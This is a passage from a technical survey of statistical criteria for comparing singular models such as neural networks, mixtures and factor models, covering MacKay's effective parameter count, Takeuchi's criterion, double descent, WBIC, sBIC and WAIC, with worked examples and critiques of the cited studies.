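In the early 1990s David MacKay applied this sum to neural networks. The μ_j are now the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the total training loss nL_n at the trained weights. In a Gaussian approximation, the data reduce the variance of the weights along the jth eigenvector from 1/α to 1/(μ_j + α), so each term is the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove.

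If the loss is quadratic, half of MacKay's count, γ/2, also estimates λ, the coefficient of log n in Watanabe's free-energy formula. The free energy then contains the term ½ Σ log(1 + μ_j/α). Each μ_j is proportional to n, so the derivative of this term with respect to log n is γ/2.

John Moody's 1992 count is again based on the sum of ∂ŷ_i/∂y_i. It uses the curvature at the trained weights to estimate how much each fitted value would change if its target changed slightly and the network were retrained. With squared error and a penalty on the weights, it reduces to MacKay's count when the predictions are nearly linear in the weights.

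Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived MacKay's sum under the name effective dimension. They compute only the largest eigenvalues, because a modern network has too many to compute them all. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses the same name for a different quantity, which depends on the Fisher matrix across the whole parameter space. For large models, this quantity is of order d whenever the matrix has full rank.

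### A spectrum with a gap and one without

MacKay's count requires a value of α, and the choice matters unless the eigenvalues fall into two well-separated groups. Two invented models with eight parameters each illustrate this. The first has four large eigenvalues (8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000) and four small ones (0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001). The eigenvalues of the second fall by a factor of ten at each step, from 1,000 to 0.0001.

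| Prior precision α | Count with a gap | Count without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.10 | 5.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.98 | 2.50 |

With a gap, the count stays close to four while α changes a thousandfold, but it falls to 2.30 at α = 2,000, which lies above the gap. Without a gap, the count drops by one each time α rises tenfold. If an analyst used this count in place of d in BIC, with n = 10,000, a tenfold change in α would change the implied odds between this model and a fixed competitor by a factor of 100.

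The count also depends on n, because each term depends only on the ratio μ/α and every μ grows in proportion to n. Multiplying n by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so the second model would gain about one effective parameter. Maddox and colleagues cite earlier work that typically found a gap in trained networks between a few large eigenvalues and the rest, which were near zero. But in 2026 researchers found no such gap in the Fisher spectrum of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

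Counting only nonzero eigenvalues avoids the need to choose α. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, define a network's local dimension as the rank of its Fisher matrix. This rank cannot exceed the number of data points times the number of outputs, but they note that a tiny eigenvalue still counts as a full dimension. Ignoring eigenvalues below a threshold would fix this, but the analyst would have to choose the threshold, much as they would choose α.

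### What curvature at one point misses

The count can be wrong even when the spectrum has a gap, because curvature does not capture a fourth-power rise in the loss. For example, the network y = w²x, which multiplies its input by the same weight w in two layers, has λ = ¼ when the true output is zero, so the correct count is ½. The expected loss has no curvature at w = 0, which gives a count of 0. But noise in a real data set adds curvature to the training loss. With a million observations, and with inputs and noise of variance 1, μ at the training minimum is typically in the thousands, so the count is almost exactly 1 when α = 1. More data does not bring either count closer to ½.

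Rescaling the weights can also change the count without changing the predictions. For example, suppose a network fits its data exactly and contains a ReLU unit with incoming weight b and output weight a. With suitably scaled inputs, the only nonzero eigenvalue for these two weights is a² + b². At α = 1, the count is 0.67 when a = b = 1, but 0.99 when a = 0.1 and b = 10, although the unit computes the same function. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and compare only models with the same parameterization.

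The Gaussian approximation also treats every flat direction as a straight line, but the set of equivalent settings is often curved. For this ReLU unit, it is the curve ab = 1. A straight step of length 1 along the tangent at a = b = 1 reduces the product to ½ and so halves the unit's output. A Gaussian posterior therefore includes settings that fit badly and leaves out others that fit perfectly. The approximation also fails where curves of equivalent settings cross. In y = a·tanh(bx), the count computed from the expected loss is near 1 on an arm of the cross and 0 at the center, although λ is ½ at both.

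In at least one small network, though, the flat directions extended a long way. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points in the plane. They moved the weights by half the weight vector's length within the space of the 500 flattest directions, and the label the classifier gave each point did not change. A step about a hundred times smaller in the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. MacKay's count can therefore describe the region around a trained network reasonably well, even where it does not give λ.

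### Takeuchi's correction and its tests

Takeuchi's information criterion extends AIC to models that cannot represent the truth. With J the Hessian of the average loss and G the covariance matrix of the gradients at single observations, the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}G).$$

When the model is correct, G = J and the trace is d, as in AIC. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) calls the trace Moody's effective number of parameters. According to *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019), Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari rediscovered the correction in 1994 as the network information criterion, a tool for choosing the number of hidden units.

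The trace corrects for a wrong model rather than for flat directions, and it can exceed d. If a linear regression assumes noise of variance 1 but the true variance is 4, then G = 4J and the trace is 4d.

Inverting J causes trouble in a network because a direction with curvature h and gradient variance g contributes g/h to the trace, and this ratio is undefined when both are zero and very sensitive to error when h is small. For example, h = 0.000001 and g = 0.0001 contribute 100. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue of J. A constant of 0.000001 reduces the contribution to 50, and a constant of 0.001 reduces it to about 0.1. Thomas and colleagues instead discard eigenvalues below a fixed fraction of the largest. With both methods, the result again depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Damping also makes the trace depend on the parameterization, whereas the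 undamped trace does not when J is invertible.

Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion on small networks, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, using images shrunk to 7 × 7 grayscale pixels. It predicted the gap between test and training loss much better than the trace of the Hessian alone. In a separate test that varied the size of a one-hidden-layer network, it came closer to the true gap than AIC did. But they computed both matrices on test data, and anyone with labeled test data can measure the test loss directly. The experiments therefore support the formula but don't show that it can replace a held-out set.

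In a revision of a paper first submitted in 2022, Naganuma and colleagues extended the tests to more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures and used held-out data to estimate the correction. Using the full matrices was feasible only for networks with at most 720 parameters. For the image classifier ResNet-8, the matrices would have needed over 200 terabytes of memory. For larger networks, the study used only the matrices' diagonals or the ratio tr(G)/tr(F), where F is the Fisher matrix. The table gives rank correlations with the gap between training and test loss. The layers of the linear networks have no nonlinear function. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

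| Network | Full matrices | Ratio of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, nonlinear | 0.53 | −0.46 |
| 3 layers, nonlinear | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| 3 layers, nonlinear, skip connections | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| 3 layers, linear | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 3 layers, linear, skip connections | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 images | – | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images | – | 0.90 |

The high correlations for the large networks give little information about effective parameters. If G is a constant multiple c of F, the full trace is c times the number of constrained directions, but the ratio is c regardless of that number. Each correlation also covers training runs of only one architecture, so d never varies and the experiment does not test whether the criterion can choose a network's size. For the two-layer network, switching from the full matrices to the ratio reversed the sign of the correlation.

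Naganuma and colleagues attribute the better results on large networks to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network trains almost like a linear model in its weights. They argue that this restores the conditions for Takeuchi's derivation, including an invertible Fisher matrix, because the Fisher matrix shares its eigenvalues with the kernel, a matrix with one row per training output. But the two share only their nonzero eigenvalues. VGG-16 has over 3,000 parameters per training image, so almost all the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix on the training data are zero. ReLU rescaling also leaves flat directions at any width. This theory therefore does not explain the correlations, although they are real. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, included Takeuchi's criterion in a broader benchmark and found that the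 usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the test conditions.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the point where the model can first fit every training example, then falls again as more parameters are added. Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this pattern in 2019, although researchers had seen it in simple networks and linear models by around 1990. A penalty that grows with d cannot account for the second fall. In *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) note that error curves vary a great deal in practice, and stress that error can be low even when d is far above n.

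Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose n = 100 outputs are pure noise with variance 1, and the d features are independent standard normal variables. When d is close to n, the features can barely reproduce the outputs. Doing so takes very large coefficients, which lead to large errors on new inputs. When d is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit exactly. The usual choice is the shortest, and each extra feature allows it to be shorter. The average excess squared error on new data is d/(n − d − 1) below the peak and n/(d − n − 1) above it.

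| d | Excess test error | tr(S) on training inputs | Curth and colleagues' count on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 |

The degrees of freedom stay at 100 beyond the peak, because every fitted value simply equals its own output. The count in the last column instead uses the weights s(x) that the method gives the training outputs when it predicts at a new input x:

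$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2,$$

where x₁ to x_m are the new inputs. It gives about the same value for 10 features as for 1,000, and their errors also match.

Curth and colleagues used this count to re-examine the decision trees, boosting and linear regression in Belkin and colleagues' study. They found that each experiment had increased the number of parameters in two ways, one after the other. The tree experiment first added leaves to a single tree and, once the tree could grow no further, averaged more and more trees. Error was U-shaped or leveled off as leaves increased, and it fell steadily as trees increased. The peak in error appeared where the experimenters switched, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

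In linear regression, the switch happens automatically at d = n. Curth and colleagues prove that beyond this point, the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly is the same as least squares on n combinations of the features, computed without using the outputs. Extra features improve those combinations but do not add fitted coefficients. When they plotted test error against p_test instead of d, the curves in all three examples became U-shaped again.

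This result is partly built into the measure. For fixed weights, p_test is n times the variance that noise in the training outputs adds to a prediction, divided by the noise variance. In the pure-noise example, this added variance is the entire excess error, so plotting error against p_test must give a straight line. On the real image data, error also includes bias, so the U shape is an empirical finding. Among boosted models that all fit their training data, those with a lower p_test tended to have lower test error. Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests a way to select models using new inputs but not their labels.

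The study leaves deep networks as an open question. A trained network has no ready-made weights s(x), because the features it learns depend on the outputs. Wide networks that train like linear models may behave like the regression example, but the study does not test this.

Maddox and colleagues trained versions of the deep image classifier ResNet18 with different widths. They computed MacKay's count from the 100 largest eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 100 at any width. Among networks with training loss below 0.1, the count had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. A much simpler measure, the logarithm of a norm of the weights along all paths through the network, did equally well. When depth varied too, this measure had the higher correlation, 0.98 against 0.93.

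Maddox and colleagues also report that the count follows double descent in linear regression. Curth and colleagues object that, without a penalty, α goes to zero and the count stays at n beyond the peak. A fixed positive α does not make the count fall, because adding a feature never lowers the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. The count can fall only if the features, the loss or α change scale as d grows. MacKay's count therefore does not explain the second descent in linear regression, and its success on ResNet18 is an observed correlation that still needs an explanation.

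## Criteria for singular models: WBIC, sBIC and WAIC

Singular learning theory offers two ways to estimate the free energy, even though curvature at one trained setting does not determine the learning coefficient λ. WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, averages the loss over a wide region around the best settings, so the result reflects λ without the analyst having to know its value. sBIC, the singular BIC, uses values of λ that mathematicians have derived for particular families of models. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, instead estimates loss on new data and is the singular counterpart of AIC.

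### Why one temperature is enough for WBIC

Tempering a posterior means raising the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior. Physicists call β the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the result is the prior and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Values in between give the data less weight than usual. With E_β for the average over this tempered posterior, Watanabe defines

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[nL_n(w)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

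WBIC is the total training loss averaged over a single tempered posterior. It has no separate penalty term. Most parameter settings in the tempered posterior fit worse than the best one, and the resulting increase in the average loss serves as the penalty.

The average of nL_n over the posterior at inverse temperature β, written E_β[nL_n], equals the free energy at exactly one value of β, which Watanabe calls the optimal inverse temperature. To see why, let F(β) = −log ∫ e^(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw. Then F(0) = 0, because the prior φ integrates to one, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is E_β[nL_n], so the free energy is the average of this derivative over β from 0 to 1. The derivative falls steadily as β increases, because larger values of β concentrate the posterior on settings with lower loss, so it equals its average at only one β.

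That value approaches 1/log n as n grows. Recall that the prior probability of the settings with excess loss below t shrinks like t^λ. Leaving aside noise and logarithmic factors, the total excess loss u = nK(w) then has a density proportional to

$$u^{\lambda-1}e^{-\beta u}$$

under the tempered posterior. This is a gamma distribution, with mean λ/β and variance λ/β². At β = 1/log n the mean is λ log n, which is the leading penalty in the free energy. In a regular model each of the d directions contributes 1/(2β), for a total of (d/2) log n, and Watanabe proves that WBIC and BIC then differ by an amount that vanishes as n grows.

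The full proof must account for noise in the data. In Hironaka's coordinates, where the excess loss is a product of even powers, the noise enters the tempered posterior multiplied by √β. Because β goes to zero, Watanabe can expand in √β and keep only the first terms. A random error of order √(log n) remains. If the model can represent the truth, the standard deviation of this error is at most about √(λ log n / 2). For the three-parameter network with λ = 3/4, this bound is 2.3 at a million observations, compared with a penalty of 10.4. In some models, including all regular ones, the error cancels.

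WBIC also misses the smaller term in the free energy, −(m−1) log log n. In the two-parameter example with K = a²b², the average of nK at n = 1,000,000 is 5.86, compared with an exact −log Z of 4.96 and a BIC penalty of 13.82, so WBIC removes about nine tenths of BIC's error.

### The sampling procedure

Analysts usually compute the average with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their probability under the tempered posterior. Watanabe used the Metropolis algorithm:

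1. Set β = 1/log n. For n = 500 this is 0.161.
2. From the current setting, propose a new one by adding a small random number to every parameter.
3. Compare the prior times the likelihood to the power β at the two settings. Move if the new value is higher. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one.
4. Discard the early steps, which depend on where the walk began.
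5. Continue the walk, record nL_n(w) at regular intervals, and average the records.

In the test described below, Watanabe discarded 50,000 steps and then kept every hundredth setting until there were 2,000. Under the gamma distribution, if λ = 17 and n = 500, the recorded losses have a standard deviation of √17 × 6.21, or about 26. The average of 2,000 independent samples would have a standard error of about 0.6, but successive settings in a Markov chain are correlated, which makes the error larger.

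The same samples also give an estimate of λ. Watanabe reweights them to match a second temperature, β = 1.5/log n, then divides the difference between the two average losses by the difference between the two values of 1/β. The subtraction cancels the part of the loss that does not depend on β, leaving λ.

### Watanabe's reduced-rank regression test

Reduced-rank regression predicts several outputs from several inputs through a narrow linear hidden layer. With six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, the prediction is BAx, where A is an H × 6 matrix and B is 6 × H. The model has 12H weights. But multiplying A by any invertible H × H matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, so H² directions in weight space are flat everywhere, leaving H(12 − H) others.

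Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 500 points from a model of rank 3 and computed WBIC for ranks 1 to 6. WBIC was lowest at rank 3 in all 100 data sets.

| Rank H | Half the raw count | Half the count without symmetries | λ from theory | Average estimate of λ | WBIC above rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 14.69 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 16 | 15.74 | 12.2 |
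| 6 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 16.53 | 16.6 |

At rank 6, half the raw parameter count is 36, more than twice the theoretical λ of 17. An analyst can reduce the 36 to 18 by removing the symmetries by hand. The remaining difference of 1 comes from the singularities that a reduced count cannot handle. The estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 0.88 between data sets, so one data set would barely distinguish 17 from 18. The average estimate is also about 0.5 too low, which Watanabe attributes to terms smaller than log n.

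This was an easy test of model selection, because rank 2 scored about 3,000 worse than rank 3 and no reasonable criterion would have chosen too small a model. BIC without the symmetries would almost certainly have avoided larger ranks too. Its penalty rises by 2.5 log 500, or 15.5, from rank 3 to rank 4, while fitting noise with one more rank typically raises the log-likelihood by only a few units. Watanabe presents the experiment as an illustration of the method, and it shows that sampling can recover λ in a model with 72 weights.

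### sBIC: averaging over the possible truths

Even where theory supplies λ, its value depends on the unknown true distribution, so it cannot be used directly in place of sampling. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, demonstrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, whose three parameters are the two means and a mixing weight. They simulated data sets of 50 to 100 points and computed the ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution. For data from two separate normals, twice the logarithm of this ratio fell by 2.98 for each unit of log n, close to BIC's figure of 3. For data from a single normal, it fell by 1.62, and the theoretical figure is 1.5. The right penalty for a second component therefore depends on whether the data have a second component, which is what the analyst wants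 to find out.

Using the fitted model as an estimate of the true distribution nearly always gives BIC again. A fitted two-component mixture almost never coincides exactly with a single normal, so its λ is nearly always 3/2.

Drton and Plummer instead average over the possibilities. Let λ_ij and m_ij be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model i when the truth is a typical member of its submodel j. If the truth is of that kind, the marginal likelihood of model i is roughly

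$$L_{ij} = \hat P_i\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}},$$

where P̂_i is the highest likelihood that model i reaches. The estimate for model i is a weighted average of these values, and each submodel's own estimated marginal likelihood is its weight:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} L_{ij}L_j}{\sum_{j\le i} L_j}.$$

The sums run over model i and all its submodels on the list of candidates. L_i appears on both sides, so each model gives an equation to solve. For the smallest model, the solution is L_11, the BIC value. Each larger model then gives a quadratic equation with exactly one positive root. Drton and Plummer define sBIC as log L_i, so higher is better, and its negative estimates the free energy.

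Suppose an analyst compares a single normal distribution with a mixture of two, using n = 1,000 points. The coefficients are λ₁₁ = 1/2, λ₂₁ = 3/4 and λ₂₂ = 3/2. The table gives the estimated odds of two components over one, depending on how much the second component raises the log-likelihood.

| Gain in log-likelihood | If the truth has two components (L₂₂/L₁) | If it has one (L₂₁/L₁) | sBIC (L₂/L₁) |
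|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 26 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 22 | 3,900 | 74 |
| 15 | 3,300 | 580,000 | 3,400 |

The column for two components also gives the BIC result. When the gain is small, one component is plausible, so sBIC mostly uses the light penalty that applies in that case. When the gain is 15, one component is no longer plausible and sBIC nearly equals BIC. At a gain of 5 the two criteria disagree, with BIC favoring one component by almost 7 to 1 and sBIC favoring two by almost 5 to 1.

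Drton and Plummer acknowledge that they motivated these equations heuristically rather than deriving them. They prove that if some candidate is correct, sBIC selects the smallest correct one with probability tending to one. They also prove that, for every correct candidate, sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood by an amount that stays bounded. The proof requires the likelihood gain from surplus structure to stay bounded, which fails for normal mixtures whose means can be arbitrarily large.

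In tests, sBIC needed less data than BIC to find the right model. Drton and Plummer simulated reduced-rank regressions with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and true rank 5. With 300 data points, sBIC found rank 5 in the vast majority of 200 runs, while BIC nearly always chose 3 or 4. With 1,000 points, each criterion made two mistakes. WBIC's choices varied more, but Drton and Plummer ran it with the default prior from Watanabe's code and say a better prior would probably improve them.

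Factor analysis shows how much difference exact coefficients can make. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that for p measured variables, k fitted factors and r true ones,

$$\lambda_{kr} = \frac{p(k+2) + r(p-k+1)}{4},$$

provided that the prior is smooth and positive everywhere and the true covariance matrix is a typical one for r factors. With ten variables and two true factors, λ is 14.5 for the two-factor model and 16.5 for the three-factor model. The third factor should therefore cost 2 log n, half of the 4 log n that BIC charges. BIC still finds the right number of factors eventually, as Nguyen and Hirose proved, but it overstates the evidence against the third.

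Formulas for λ exist only for a limited set of models. According to Drton and colleagues, deriving one by Hironaka's method is infeasible for statistical problems of practical size. sBIC can use upper bounds on λ instead, and even rough bounds improve on BIC, but no useful bounds are available for large modern networks.

### How the prior changes sBIC

sBIC doesn't require the analyst to specify a full prior, but λ depends on how much prior probability lies near the singular settings. Drton and Plummer examined this for latent class analysis, which explains people's answers to yes-or-no questions by assigning each person to a hidden class. A number φ controls the prior on the class sizes. φ = 1 makes all combinations of sizes equally likely, and larger values make nearly empty classes less likely.

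In simulations with eight questions, four equally large classes and 100 respondents, BIC found four classes in 53 of 100 data sets. With φ = 4, sBIC found them in 96, and with φ = 3, in 62. With φ = 1, sBIC nearly always chose six classes, the largest number allowed, in every setting tested. Even with 500 respondents and φ = 2, sBIC chose the right number of classes in only 18% of cases.

An empty class leaves all eight of its answer probabilities free. If the prior gives much weight to empty classes, a six-class model contains a large region that behaves exactly like a four-class model, and its λ is hardly larger than the four-class model's. The marginal likelihood then barely penalizes the two surplus classes. Drton and Plummer recommend setting φ to half the number of questions or slightly more, mainly because this worked well in simulations. They prove that sBIC is also consistent for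 smaller values of φ, so consistency is a poor guide to how it performs on a few hundred observations.

### WAIC: a variance in place of a parameter count

WAIC estimates how well a Bayesian forecast predicts new data. The forecast for an observation x is the average of p(x | w) over the ordinary posterior, with β = 1. In Watanabe's definition,

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_w\left[p(x_i\mid w)\right] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_w\left[\log p(x_i\mid w)\right].$$

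The first term of WAIC is the forecast's training loss. The second measures how much each observation's log-likelihood varies across the posterior. To compute both, the analyst samples parameter settings from the posterior and records every observation's log-likelihood at each setting.

Comparing WAIC with leave-one-out cross-validation explains why WAIC adds a variance. Removing observation i from the data divides the posterior by p(x_i | w), and the loss of the resulting forecast on that observation is log E_w[1/p(x_i | w)], where E_w is the average over the posterior from all the data. Suppose log p(x_i | w) has mean μ and variance σ² under that posterior. To second order, the leave-one-out loss is −μ + σ²/2, while the training loss is −μ − σ²/2. WAIC adds the difference, σ², to the training loss. It therefore approximates leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting the model, and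 Watanabe proved in 2010 that the two are asymptotically equivalent in singular models as well.

In a regular model, the sum of these variances is close to tr(J⁻¹G), the trace in Takeuchi's criterion, and approaches d when the model is correct. But computing the variances does not require inverting J. Parameter directions that leave every prediction unchanged add nothing to them, so ReLU rescaling, for example, causes no difficulty.

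Watanabe showed that, for singular models, the forecast's loss on new data averages L(w₀) + λ/n. Its training loss averages L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n, where ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. The sum of the variances averages 2ν, so dividing it by n and adding it to the training loss matches the average loss on new data, with an error of order 1/n². This error is much smaller than λ/n, the average gap between the forecast's loss and that of the best setting.

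This accuracy holds only on average over data sets. Expansions that Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, collect from earlier work imply that

$$\left[G - L(w_0)\right] + \left[\mathrm{WAIC} - L_n(w_0)\right] \approx \frac{2\lambda}{n},$$

where G is the forecast's actual loss on new data. When an unlucky data set makes the forecast worse than usual, the second bracket is smaller than usual by the same amount. WAIC will tend to look too good in just the cases where a warning would be most useful. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness, because it agrees with WAIC to this order.

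WAIC also describes the averaged forecast and not any single trained network, whose excess loss can be much larger.

### How accurate WBIC's value is

*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2016) compared WBIC with better estimates of the free energy. WBIC was usually too low, so it overestimated the marginal likelihood.

Their simplest example shows why. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose prior is normal with variance v. If the data average to zero, the penalty in the free energy is ½ log(1 + nv), which grows without limit as the prior widens. WBIC's penalty is

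$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n/\log n + 1/v},$$

which never exceeds ½ log n. With n = 50, WBIC is too low by 1.2 when v = 10 and by 3.5 when v = 1,000. Like BIC, it nearly ignores the cost of spreading the prior over a wide range. That cost stays constant as n grows, so the error does not contradict Watanabe's theorem.

Friel and colleagues then compared pairs of regressions on two real data sets. The pine data contain the strengths of 42 pieces of wood, and the Pima data contain diabetes diagnoses for 532 women. The reference values are exact for the pine data and come from Laplace's method for the Pima data. A unit-information prior carries about as much information as one observation.

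| Data and prior | Free energy, model 1: reference / WBIC | Free energy, model 2: reference / WBIC | Odds for the better model: reference / WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, informative | 310.1 / 308.3 | 301.7 / 299.8 | 4,554 / 4,469 |
| Pine, unit-information | 327.2 / 331.0 | 324.9 / 329.5 | 10.0 / 4.5 |
| Pima, wide | 257.3 / 251.5 | 259.9 / 253.5 | 13.9 / 9.3 |
| Pima, unit-information | 244.3 / 244.3 | 243.0 / 243.0 | 4.0 / 4.0 |

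WBIC selected the better model each time, even where its value was off by several units, because the errors for the two models were similar. In the first row, they almost cancel. This is less likely when the models have very different numbers of parameters, since a wide prior contributes some error for each parameter. In the second row, WBIC is too high, which is an exception to the general pattern.

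The unit-information priors were centered using the data, which makes the result in the last row easier to achieve. If a prior concentrates on parameter settings that fit well, the average loss changes little between β = 0 and β = 1, so the choice of temperature hardly matters. With the informative prior on the pine data, the temperature that would have given the exact answer for one of the models was 0.19, whereas WBIC uses 1/log 42, or about 0.27.

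Friel and colleagues also tested WBIC on a normal mixture, which is a singular model. They simulated 50 data sets from three components with means −5, 0 and 5, at sizes 50 and 1,000. WBIC again tended to be too low compared with an estimate from 40 temperatures. The set-up suggests that the fitted mixture also had three components. If so, its best parameter settings are isolated copies of one another, λ is d/2, and the bias comes from the prior or the sample size. The test then doesn't show how WBIC performs when the fitted mixture has a surplus component, which is the case WBIC was designed for.

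WBIC's main advantage in these comparisons was speed. On the Pima data, it took less than a tenth as long as the method that samples at many temperatures.

### Combining the criteria

Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, propose a criterion, LS, that takes its fit term from WAIC and its penalty from sBIC:

$$\mathrm{LS} = nT_n + \lambda\log n,$$

where T_n is the training loss of the averaged forecast. This avoids the maximum of the likelihood, which sBIC needs and which can be hard to find or may not exist. If λ is known, the error in LS stays bounded as n grows, whereas WBIC's can grow like √(log n). If λ has to be estimated from tempered samples, LS has an error of the same order as WBIC's.

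Liu and Suzuki tested LS on two simulated normal mixtures, one with two true components and one with three. LS chose correctly both times. So did WBIC at the temperature it is defined for, β = 1/log n. Liu and Suzuki call WBIC unstable because its choice depended on the temperature, but it chose one component too many only at β = 10/log n. At that temperature, by Watanabe's theorem, the penalty shrinks to a tenth of λ log n and the average no longer estimates the free energy. The bound on λ that they quote for mixtures also depends on the true number of components, which an analyst would not know. The theory therefore supports LS more than these two examples do.

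Hayashi and colleagues address a different inconvenience, which is that WAIC and WBIC require samples at different temperatures. They prove that, on average over data sets,

$$n\,\mathrm{WAIC} \approx \mathrm{WBIC} - \lambda(\log n - 1) + \nu_\beta,$$

with an error that vanishes as n grows. Here ν_β is the singular fluctuation at β = 1/log n. The equation replaces the penalty λ log n by λ, the excess loss of the forecast summed over n observations, and ν_β corrects for the effect of noise on the tempered average.

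Every term on the right can be estimated from WBIC's samples. Hayashi and colleagues estimate λ with a formula from Toru Imai, β² times the variance of nL_n(w). This matches the gamma distribution above, whose variance is λ/β². In principle, an analyst who wants both criteria then needs only half the sampling. But once estimates replace λ and ν_β, the theorem only bounds the error in n·WAIC to order √(log n), which grows with n, while the complexity term is the constant λ. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the shortcut can rank models that fit about equally well. Hayashi and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

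### A causal model at a singular point

The singular cases so far involve surplus components or factors. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (Zhou, Ng and Zhang, 2026) studies a case where the graph has no surplus edges by construction, but a coincidence among the coefficients makes one edge undetectable. In these graphs, arrows represent linear causal effects, and a second kind of edge joins two variables that share an unobserved cause.

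In their example, five variables form a chain of effects, and four pairs also share hidden causes. For most coefficient values, the data determine every edge. But when the effect of the second variable on the third is −1/2 and the other coefficients have certain values, removing one hidden-cause edge leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If that effect is +1/2 instead, the edge is detectable.

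Zhou and colleagues scored the true graph and the smaller one on 30 data sets of 1,000 points. With the coefficient at +1/2, both BIC and WBIC favored the true graph by a wide margin. At −1/2, BIC favored the smaller graph by 5.7 on average, which is the penalty for the extra edge (log 1,000 = 6.9 on the doubled scale) minus a small gain in fit. The two graphs were practically tied on WBIC, with averages of 8012.9 for the true graph and 8013.9 for the smaller one.

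Zhou and colleagues treat BIC's choice as a failure because it discards the true graph, but whether it is a failure depends on the aim. At the singular point both graphs describe the data equally well, and a consistent criterion should choose the smaller of two correct models. No score that depends only on the distribution of these five variables could show that the missing edge exists. WBIC's near-tie is still a better guide for a scientist, because BIC's choice comes from a difference in parameter count, which isn't evidence about the edge.

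Their faster version of WBIC replaces the tempered posterior with independent normal distributions, one for each parameter, which gradient methods can fit quickly. It made the same clear choice as the sampled WBIC at +1/2 and also came close to a tie at −1/2. But it approximates the posterior poorly, and its values differed from those of the sampled WBIC by 31 to 62, while the whole BIC penalty for one edge is 3.5 on WBIC's scale. Its rankings are reliable only if its errors are nearly equal for all the models compared, or if the models differ greatly in fit.

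### Fixed models and growing data

The theorems behind all three criteria hold for a fixed model as n grows. For WBIC, the gamma distribution gives a rough check on whether n is large enough. Under the tempered posterior, the average excess loss per observation is λ log n / n, and the theory describes only settings where the excess loss is small. For a network with λ = 100,000 and a million training examples, this average is 1.4. Guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a total loss of only 2.3, so most of this tempered posterior would lie far from the well-trained settings whose geometry λ describes. The analyst could still compute the WBIC average, but no theorem would connect it to the free energy.

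WBIC and WAIC also require samples that represent the whole posterior. A Markov chain can take a very long time to move between separate regions of good settings, and each Metropolis step requires the loss on all n observations. sBIC does not use posterior samples, but it needs the highest likelihood of every candidate model, which can also be hard to find. When Drton and Plummer fitted normal mixtures to a standard set of galaxy velocities, they ran the fitting algorithm from 5,000 random starting points for each model.

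Ordinary training doesn't produce the posterior samples that WBIC needs. Ohzeki proposes a version of WBIC that treats the distribution of networks after a fixed amount of training as if it were a posterior with its own effective loss. The free energy then contains a learning coefficient that depends on the algorithm and can rise or fall with training time. The argument assumes that the effective loss is analytic, which Ohzeki acknowledges is not true for every training method. No experiments have tested the proposal yet. For large networks, researchers have instead adapted WBIC's sampling to the neighborhood of one trained parameter setting.

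## Estimating the learning coefficient of large trained networks

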